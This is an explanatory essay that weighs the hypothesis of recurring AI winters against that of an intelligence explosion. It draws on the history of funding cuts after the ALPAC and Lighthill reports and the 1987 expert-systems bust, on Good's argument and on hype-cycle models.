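# AI winters or an intelligence explosion: two hypotheses about the timing of AI progress

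## What the two hypotheses claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do. An *AI boom*, which some writers call an AI spring or summer, is a period of rising funding, interest and expectations. An *AI winter* is a period of years after a boom in which funding and interest fall sharply. Historians of the field usually count two winters, which began around 1974 and 1987. The boom that started in the 2010s continues in 2026.

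The *cycle hypothesis* is the claim that AI booms and winters will keep alternating, and that a winter will follow the present boom too. The *tipping-point hypothesis* is the claim that AI progress will pass a threshold beyond which it speeds itself up and does not fall back. The result would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI accelerates AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Both hypotheses are older than the present boom, and neither began as a reply to the other.

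### Where the phrase "AI winter" comes from

In 1984, during an AI boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. Large companies were setting up AI groups, mostly to build expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's stored knowledge to a narrow problem. One panel at the meeting discussed whether the enthusiasm would end badly. Its transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), contains the best-known early use of the phrase "AI winter".

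Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the panel, asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later. In this scenario, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative has collapsed because its autonomous vehicles do not work, and Japan's government has given up on its "fifth generation" computer project. Every start-up has failed, the big companies have lost interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything with AI in the title. McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely.

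Roger Schank of Yale, another speaker on the panel, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and was frightened of big business instead. Companies had filled their AI groups with people who barely knew the field, and when those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to officials near the top of the Department of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who also spoke, doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding at all. He considered four mistaken beliefs a customer might hold, about what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how often projects succeed and how well a finished system performs. In each case he thought the customer would end up better informed and would keep paying. A popular account of the panel credits Schank and McDermott with describing a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic,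 the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The transcript contains no such chain, so the description doesn't have their authority, though it is still a handy summary of how a winter could come about.

The rest of the discussion covered much of what people still argue about. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, listed four possible futures: unabated growth, a shakeout, a retreat to where the field had been four or five years earlier, and a full winter. He expected the shakeout, and thought government funding would hold up. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks and becomes less fragile instead of bursting. A mathematician in the audience said that most high-technology fields go through boom and bust, as aerospace had after Sputnik. A man from a large corporation replied, in effect, that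 steady demand for modest applications would make the booms and busts less severe.

### What would have to be true for the cycle to repeat

The cycle hypothesis claims that AI booms end in disappointment, that funding rises and falls with optimism about AI, and that the present boom is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the others.

Testing whether booms end in disappointment requires comparing dated promises with dated results. At the panel, Schank described a promise of his own that he had failed to keep. Ten years earlier, a fellow researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. Anecdotes like this are easy to collect, though, and a fair test would also count the promises that people kept.

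John McDermott disputed the claim that money follows mood, which is logically separate from the claim about disappointment. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a 2023 essay written for an online forum, describes a modern case. Self-driving cars plainly missed expectations and lost public interest, but investment in them seemed to have hardly declined, though the data was thin. If that pattern is common, unmet hopes are poor evidence of a coming winter.

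The same essay defines a winter as a drop of at least half in annual global investment in AI, which observers can check. A loss of excitement or a levelling-off of spending would not count. The threshold is arbitrary, and a single bad year would meet it, though a winter is usually thought to last several. But without some threshold, believers in the cycle and sceptics could each classify any dip to suit their own view.

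The claim that the present boom resembles the earlier ones is the hardest to make precise, partly because the earlier ones did not much resemble each other. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some leading researchers thought human-level machines might be a couple of decades away. In his reading, the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems, and few experts then discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. So "the same kind" has to mean something more abstract than a shared hope, such as that spending depends on expectations the technology cannot meet in the time investors will wait. That description can be checked against the historical record of the 1974 and 1987 winters, but whether it fits today depends largely on what AI products earn compared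 with what they cost.

### Good's argument

Writers usually trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough "it can be put to work on designing an even better machine". He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

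I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), which opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

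The argument is that if people build the first machine, the rest follows. It contains no date, and the dates Good added were wrong. In 1959 he guessed about 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to around 1994, give or take ten years. These misses are a reason to distrust confident timelines, but they aren't evidence against the argument, because nobody had built the machine needed to test it.

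The conditional also has a gap, because progress need not explode even if each machine can design a better one. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, every machine is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first. Some of the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in 2016 concern this gap. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises them, returns might diminish, intelligence might have an upper limit, and better learning algorithms might be very hard to find. According to the review, an explosion may begin once machines reach a "critical level" of self-improvement capability. The tipping-point hypothesis rests on the idea that AI helps with AI research until it passes that level, after which the process sustains itself.

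### What a tipping point requires today

Good imagined a single machine that outdoes everyone, whereas present-day versions of the idea concern an industry. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less, and calls this a qualitative shift from the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". Its 22 signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, companies with a stake in the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead defines an explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while computing power and human labour stay fixed. A burst that squeezed three years of progress into six months and then ended would meet only the first definition, while a slow acceleration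 that sustained itself for decades would meet only the second.

Like the cycle hypothesis, the intelligence explosion hypothesis can be divided into three claims: that AI can do AI research, that the resulting feedback outweighs the frictions, and that the change is not reversed.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. It comes in degrees, the last of which is full automation, with no human researcher needed. A common measure of the early stages is *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or a company's research output. An uplift of 2 means twice the output. Chan and colleagues place the industry somewhere in between. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer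 systems are probably getting close.

Feedback alone is nothing unusual. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, and no explosion has followed. The difference, according to Chan and colleagues, may lie in how much of the work AI takes over. Each generation of systems enlarges the effective research workforce, that workforce builds a better generation, and as the systems do a growing share of the tasks, each advance speeds up more of the whole. Four frictions push the other way:

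- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and additional researchers duplicate each other's work.
- Research needs data, and it needs computing power for experiments. The related term *training compute* means the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else.
- Some processes take time however clever the researcher is. A large training run can last three months or more.

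Economists sum up much of this contest in one number, the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. It measures how strongly added research effort raises AI progress relative to how fast ideas get harder to find. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1. A shortage of computing power or a single difficult task could stall progress even with a high *r*, because *r* does not capture every friction. Economists work out the mathematics in growth models, and researchers have tried to estimate *r* from past data.

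The least discussed claim is that the change is not reversed. Acceleration lasts only as long as *r* stays above 1, and many technologies follow an *S-curve*, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. An AI explosion would presumably reach a ceiling too, so the hypothesis depends on how high that ceiling is. If progress fell back to its old pace after a year of rapid progress, with AI systems only modestly better than human researchers, that would be an explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, but not the tipping point that the hypothesis describes.

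### Money and capability

The winter hypothesis is mainly about funding and interest, which observers can follow through investment figures, while the explosion hypothesis is mainly about what AI systems can do. The most relevant measures of capability here are the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) and the *50% time horizon*. The ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. The 50% time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

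Investment pays for chips and researchers, so a deep enough winter could postpone an explosion by years. However, an explosion in Tadepalli's sense happens with a fixed stock of computing power. Someone would need to keep the existing machines running, but spending would not need to grow.

An explosion could even follow a crash. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, points out that chips and energy may keep getting cheaper during a lull in AI, because other industries want them too. When a new technique arrives or investors return, developers can use all those resources at once. He argues that progress through scaling would have been much faster if today's language models had first appeared when computing power was a hundred times more cost-efficient. If a crash did lead to an explosion, the first hypothesis would have been right about the next few years and the second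 about the years after.

Both could also be wrong. The possible outcomes are these:

| Outcome | Funding and interest | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | Fall sharply for years | Probably improve more slowly, but need not stop |
| Plateau | Level off, or hold up on the strength of existing products | Stay near the level they have reached |
| Steady growth | Hold up or rise | Keep improving at roughly the recent pace |
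| Explosion | Probably rise, though it could begin without new money | Years of advances in months or less |
| Chosen slowdown | May stay high | Improve more slowly because companies or governments hold them back |

These outcomes can follow one another. A plateau in capabilities may bring on a winter once investors lose patience, and alarm at the first signs of an explosion may lead to a deliberate slowdown. Some outcomes also look alike. A flat capability index fits a technical plateau and a deliberate pause equally well, so telling them apart requires knowing why the index is flat. Similarly, healthy investment is evidence against a winter but not yet evidence for an explosion, because steady growth would explain it just as well.

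Few specialists seem to hold either hypothesis in its pure form. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it is. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning for one date.

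An earlier survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked what would happen after machines could outperform people at every task. The median respondent put the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, but the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point at only 20 per cent. Those answers had barely changed since 2016. However, the researchers answered before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build such systems.

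## The historical record of AI winters, 1966 to 1993

The cycle hypothesis gets most of its support from two periods, one starting around 1974 and the other around 1987. In each, several funders cut their spending over a few years, for reasons that only partly overlapped. A smaller case came in 1966, when American agencies lost faith in machine translation.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

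In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and the organisers had selected all 49 sentences, but newspapers wrote about a "robot brain" and some researchers predicted imminent breakthroughs. The US government wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, so the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for about a decade of research. When progress disappointed them, they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported its findings in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966).

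The committee decided to judge machine translation by its practical usefulness alone. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the committee considered only what American officials and scientists needed, which meant translation from Russian. There was no shortage of human translators for this work. No government translator's post was vacant, and one federal service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. Machine translation was also no faster. Documents took 109 days to go through the Air Force's system, mostly because people had to correct and produce the output, while outside contractors took 65 days or more. The committee also assumed that uncorrected machine output took twice as long to read as a good human translation, which made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

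The underlying technical problem was ambiguity. Many words have several meanings, and a program that can't identify a sentence's topic will often pick the wrong one. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins faults the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them still prototypes, with the 1954 program, built to handle a few chosen sentences. But he accepts that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money.

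ALPAC put American spending on machine translation research at $20 million over ten years, a figure later writers have often repeated. According to Hutchins, this included conferences, a British research group, linguistics work with little connection to translation, and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He puts the spending on machine translation research itself nearer $12–13 million. After the ALPAC report, substantial government funding in the United States stopped for some twenty years. But the decline had already begun, since projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard universities ended between 1962 and 1964 and Georgetown received nothing after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Research also advanced in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins's later history, *Machine Translation*, dates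 the general revival to the 1980s.

ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the basic study of language by computer. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year, even by ALPAC's high count. The committee's advice was therefore closer to a change of direction than to a withdrawal, although many readers took it to mean that the whole enterprise had failed.

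### Perceptrons

Neural networks, on which most of today's AI depends, had their own winter. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of its connections. The best-known early example was the Mark I Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US Navy funding. It had a 400-pixel camera that fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Rosenblatt predicted that perceptrons might eventually make decisions and translate languages.

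In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book about what machines with one layer of weights cannot do. A simple case shows the kind of limit involved. The machine multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and responds if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it should respond when exactly one of two lights is on:

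- Each light's weight has to be above the threshold, because either light alone must produce a response.
- The threshold cannot be below zero, because the machine must stay silent when both lights are off.
- The two weights together are then also above the threshold, so the machine wrongly responds when both lights are on.

Training alone cannot fix this. The network needs more layers, and nobody in the 1960s knew how to train a network with more layers, because each weight affects the output through many paths at once. A 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made an effective method, back-propagation, widely known. It compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

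That paper appeared seventeen years after the book. Researchers found it hard to raise major funding for neural networks in the 1970s, and by the 1980s the standard AI textbooks left the subject out or dismissed it in a sentence or two. There is no good figure for the money lost. The rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules of logic, had become dominant and was well funded, so this was not a winter for AI as a whole.

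### The Lighthill report and the British cuts

Symbolic AI had its own crisis in Britain. The Science Research Council was the main funder of British university science, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it the next year with comments from other scientists, in a collection usually known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

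Lighthill respected work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, though he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. He saw no good case for the research meant to connect them. This research, which he labelled "building robots", included work on vision, language and common-sense problem solving. Researchers who had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 admitted to him that they were disappointed. Yet in 1972 respected scientists wrote to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

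Lighthill's main technical explanation was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot can choose between ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible plans of five steps and ten billion plans of ten steps. A computer that runs ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time. He argued that programs could avoid this only when their designers put in a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. His example of success was Dendral, a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Conventional engineering often did better. A British company had built an automatic landing system for aircraft without any AI, and regulators had certified that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

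John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, to study how problems can be solved, whether by animals, people or machines. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce it. He also thought the landing system was a poor comparison because it relied on radio signals and a clear runway, while landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI.

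McCarthy conceded a good deal, however. He complained that researchers often made a computer do something new and then published it without explaining how the program worked. Some had invented supposedly general schemes of intelligence, attached dates to them, and been wrong. He judged AI "only moderately successful", with a rate of progress between those of the social and the physical sciences. The two men therefore agreed on much of the record, but disagreed about whether slow progress on a very hard problem was a reason to stop funding it.

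Donald Michie, who led the most important British AI laboratory, at the University of Edinburgh, had more at stake. His comments appeared alongside Lighthill's survey, and in 1973 he joined McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory against Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London, titled "The general purpose robot is a mirage". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh writes that the Council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. Lighthill described his task as writing an independent report. Members of the Edinburgh department had also been quarrelling, and Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer. If Haigh is right, the affair began as a dispute over one laboratory, which makes it weaker evidence that funders were reacting to the state of AI in general.

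The consequences extended beyond Edinburgh. An introduction to the collected papers describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the Council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the government's £350 million Alvey programme. By then Japan had started its own project, and British ministers were afraid of falling behind.

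### American military funding in the 1970s

In the United States, AI depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA. Haigh reports an estimate that the agency spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It funded people it trusted, without formal competition or requiring particular results. The National Academies also found that most federal support for AI had come from DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense.

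Congress then required the agency to fund only research with a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the decisive law to 1973, while other accounts trace the change to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. In Haigh's account, the politicians behind the law feared that the military had too much influence over universities during the Vietnam War. AI researchers would have lost some of their freedom under this law even if their programs had worked perfectly.

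Disappointment also contributed to the funding cuts. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build systems that understood speech, and its officials hoped for one that could respond to a pilot's voice commands. The most successful system, HARPY at Carnegie Mellon University, worked largely because its designers had built information about the possible sentences into it. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with the university in 1974. The cancellation cannot have ended the whole effort, because three organisations demonstrated their systems when the programme concluded in 1976. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much, failed to deliver, and then promised even more in their next proposals because they felt unable to promise less. He recalled that some DARPA staff wanted to teach them a lesson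 by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter at all

Haigh found that the field grew during the supposed AI winter of the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the American computing society ACM, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly near the depth of the winter. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. References to "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also became more common throughout the decade. In Haigh's view, the cuts hurt a handful of famous laboratories, and others took the story of a winter from speeches and memoirs by members of those laboratories.

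These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but weaker evidence that AI was flourishing, because computer science as a whole was growing very fast. Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), shows that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20 per cent a year. SIGART's membership grew by about 23 per cent a year between 1973 and 1978, so AI may have done little more than keep pace with the number of computer science students. Membership also costs little, and it could have grown even if research grants fell sharply.

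The case for a worldwide AI winter in the 1970s is weak if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply for years. Britain after 1973 comes closest to meeting that definition. In the United States, funding fell at the leading laboratories while interest rose. There is little evidence of a winter elsewhere, and machine translation, at least, continued to progress in Europe and Japan.

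### The expert-systems boom

The next boom grew out of Dendral, which Lighthill had praised. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create it, concluded that programs were useful because of their specialised knowledge. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a program to match a highly skilled professional.

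The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working computer configurations. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, large companies set up AI departments, and by 1985 corporations were spending over a billion dollars on AI.

Governments added to the boom, largely because they feared falling behind one another. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside a reported $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them unless they invested on a similar scale. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with the ESPRIT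 research programme. In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles, assuming that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers became more powerful.

### The bust after 1987

Expert systems had two weaknesses that more computing power could not fix. They were *brittle*: they could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules, because they had no general knowledge. They also could not learn, so people had to update the rules by hand whenever the business changed. Companies that had bought the software to save on experts therefore had to hire new ones to maintain it. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this work.

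It is unclear whether even XCON paid for itself, because some accounts give the savings as $40 million over six years rather than each year. If DEC's 59 staff cost about $100,000 each per year, which is only a guess, maintenance came to roughly $6 million a year. The system would then have barely broken even on the lower savings figure but saved far more than it cost on the higher one. Either way, Haigh argues, few other companies could afford a team of that size.

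The start of this winter is most often dated to the collapse of the market for Lisp machines in 1987. Lisp was the programming language that American AI researchers preferred, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it quickly. The market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp at a lower price. Most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Their customers could have moved the same AI programs to cheaper machines, so not all of the lost revenue should be counted as a decline in demand for AI.

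DARPA's decisions are better evidence of lost confidence. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. At the end of that year the agency gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to the cutbacks. The Strategic Computing Initiative continued, but its later money went increasingly to supercomputers and networks, so its $1 billion total doesn't show how much AI received or lost. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, and finds it misleading to call the whole effort a failure. Speech recognition had progressed well, and DART, a logistics planning tool, helped the military during the Gulf War of 1991. By a frequently repeated estimate, DART saved as much as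 DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

Japan's project lasted longer, but it had not met its main goals by 1991 and ended in June 1992. Drew McDermott's worst case from the 1984 panel was a fairly accurate forecast. The autonomous vehicle failed, start-ups closed, Texas Instruments left the field and researchers renamed their projects. He was wrong mainly about Japan, whose government funded its project for several years longer than he had imagined.

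Haigh's comparison of expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, helps to explain why the money left. The two technologies developed at about the same time. Both began as bold and disputed ideas, went through impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle became enormously successful because ordinary businesses could use their products. Both industries had early hype, so hype alone cannot explain why only the expert systems industry collapsed.

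### Budgets, labels and capabilities

Few historians dispute that there was a downturn after 1987, but they disagree about when it ended. Some accounts give 1993, others the mid-1990s or 2000, and Haigh describes a two-decade slump. The answer depends largely on the measure. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books were still declining in 2010. But AI courses survived in universities, and in South Korea both funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Galanos (2023) urges historians to think beyond summers and winters, and to write the history of AI together with that of the internet.

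Capabilities did not follow budgets down. Much of the work that led to modern AI took place during the winters, often under other names:

- **Speech and translation.** From the 1970s a group at IBM, under Fred Jelinek, replaced hand-written grammar with statistics. Its programs learned from large collections of text which word was likely to follow another. By 1984 they could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. IBM applied the same approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 it had entered the mainstream of language research. The IBM group did not regard its work as AI.
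- **Reasoning under uncertainty.** In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California published his work on Bayesian networks, which update degrees of belief as new evidence arrives. Symbolic programs had mostly treated statements as simply true or false.
- **Neural networks.** Bell Labs began training networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and by 1996 its technology was reading cheques commercially. Lighthill had written in 1972 that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach".
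- **Driving.** *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of federally funded research, describes a Carnegie Mellon system that drove a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles between Washington and San Diego. DARPA had paid for the work.

The renaming makes the winter look deeper than it was, because a count of projects or books that use the words "artificial intelligence" misses most of this research. Still, Haigh notes that AI grants became harder to get after the bust, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and young researchers. Neural networks might have advanced sooner with more support in the 1970s, although they also needed data and computing power that did not yet exist. The approach that each boom had promoted did stall. General-purpose reasoning never overcame the combinatorial explosion, and hand-written rules never produced broad competence.

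The financial record also has gaps. Most of the known sums are totals that funders spent or planned to spend, while the amounts they withdrew are known for only a few contracts. Nobody seems to have assembled a year-by-year total of AI funding for these decades. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least half in global investment, and with these gaps it is impossible to say whether either winter would meet that definition.

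### What the cases have in common

The earlier cases show most clearly how AI research depended on a few funders. Three agencies paid for American machine translation, one council paid for most British AI research, and DARPA supported the leading American laboratories, so a single report or a new office director could do great damage. The 1980s boom had more funders, with corporations spending over a billion dollars on AI by 1985, but this gave little protection against a collapse because they had all invested in the same kind of product.

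Revenue was small in every case compared with what people expected. Machine translation and the robots of the early 1970s earned almost nothing. Expert systems did earn money, but much of it came from companies that were experimenting and had no lasting use for what they bought. AI also lost support partly because funders had cheaper ways to do the same job: human translators in 1966, conventional control engineering in 1972 and general-purpose workstations in 1987.

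In all these cases, people also claimed far more than their results supported. They typically assumed that success on a small, carefully chosen problem would carry over to large, messy ones. The 49 Russian sentences are one example. Another is SHRDLU, a much-admired 1971 program that answered questions about toy blocks on a simulated table. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even within its tiny world.

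## Models of boom and bust, and how well they fit

Exaggerated claims help to explain why each boom disappointed its funders, but not why funders would believe similar claims ten or fifteen years later. Unless some mechanism keeps working after people have seen a bust, the two winters give little reason to expect another. The best-known candidate is the *hype cycle*, a graph of how expectations of a new technology rise, collapse and partly recover. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced it in 1995, and Gartner has published annual versions ever since.

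### Adding hype to maturity

In *Semantic Web*, an article about a neglected period of AI research, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain the graph's shape as the sum of two curves. Hype follows a bell-shaped curve. It rises as excitement spreads from person to person and people overestimate what the technology can do, then falls sharply once they notice its limits. Technical maturity follows an S-curve, growing faster as knowledge accumulates and leveling off at the technology's inherent limits.

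Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call these curves equations but describe them in words. A standard bell curve and a standard S-curve, with invented numbers, show how the addition works. If *t* is the number of years since the technology appeared:

- hype = 100 × e^(−(t − 3)² / 4.5)
- maturity = 60 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10) / 2))
- expectations = hype + maturity

Hype peaks at 100 in year 3, while maturity reaches half of its ceiling of 60 only in year 10. The sum passes through Gartner's five stages:

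| Year | Stage | Hype | Maturity | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Innovation trigger | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | Peak of inflated expectations | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 7 | Trough of disillusionment | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | Slope of enlightenment | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | Plateau of productivity | 0 | 60 | 60 |

At the peak, companies launch many projects, and most fail. Interest and investment then decline into a trough, which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen match with an AI winter. On the slope, early adopters work out what the technology is good for, and by the plateau it is in ordinary use.

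The depth of the trough depends on how far maturity lags behind hype. If the technology in the example reached half its ceiling in year 4 instead of year 10, expectations would fall no lower than about 52, not much below their final level of 60. So the model implies a winter when excitement fades long before the products work well, but not after every boom. If the ceiling were very low, expectations would never recover.

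This flexibility is also a weakness. The model has six adjustable numbers, which set the height, date and width of the bell and the ceiling, midpoint and speed of the S-curve. An analyst who adjusted them after the event could reproduce a great many histories, including some with no visible trough. Hype and maturity also have no common unit, so it is unclear what their sum measures.

A better model would explain why expectations overshoot. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a simulation in which expectations respond to how well a technology seems to perform, and media coverage and social signals amplify them. Adoption affects reinvestment, which in turn affects progress, and progress slows as the technology approaches its limits. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot without an outside shock. This makes the mechanism plausible, but a simulation cannot show how often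 it operates in practice. The abstract describes the empirical evidence as mixed.

### AI's history as a temperature

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined 16 published illustrations of AI's history, from journal articles, blogs and presentations, into one chart of summers and winters. They first converted each illustration to a "temperature" scale, with its highest point at +10 and its lowest at −10.

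All 16 illustrations showed the years from 2000 to 2010 as a winter. Those years included a research boom around the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines so that software agents could book appointments or buy things for their users. The 2001 article that launched the idea has more than 30,000 citations. A Google Scholar search for "software agents" returns 463 results from 1990 to 1994 and 15,700 from 2000 to 2004. None of the illustrations mentioned either subject. The reason may be that AI had a bad name and researchers avoided the term, an explanation Pitkäranta and Hyvönen take from the computer scientist Ora Lassila, who co-wrote the 2001 article.

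Search counts are a crude measure, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen acknowledge, and the number of academic papers was growing in general. Still, the example shows the limits of the temperature scale, which records what illustrators drew, and they may well have copied one another. Because the lowest point of every drawing scores −10, a mild lull in one can look as cold as a collapse in another. The chart is good evidence that people remember AI's history as a series of waves, but much weaker evidence of how much money or research there was.

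### A series of methods that level off

Each technology goes through the hype cycle only once, so for winters to recur, something has to start the process again. The programmer Glyph's essay *A Grand Unified Theory of the AI Hype Cycle*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) summarises, suggests how this happens. Someone discovers a new mechanism and names it. People who don't work with it begin to promote it as the path to true AI. When it becomes clear that it isn't, practitioners quietly build it into useful products and stop calling it AI. Then someone discovers another mechanism, and the process repeats.

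On this account, AI progresses through a series of S-curves, one for each method. This model fits the early history fairly well. Single-layer neural networks, general-purpose reasoning and hand-written expert rules all ran into limits that extra computing power could not remove. Practitioners also kept what was useful and dropped the label, as the IBM speech group and the renamed projects of the 1990s show.

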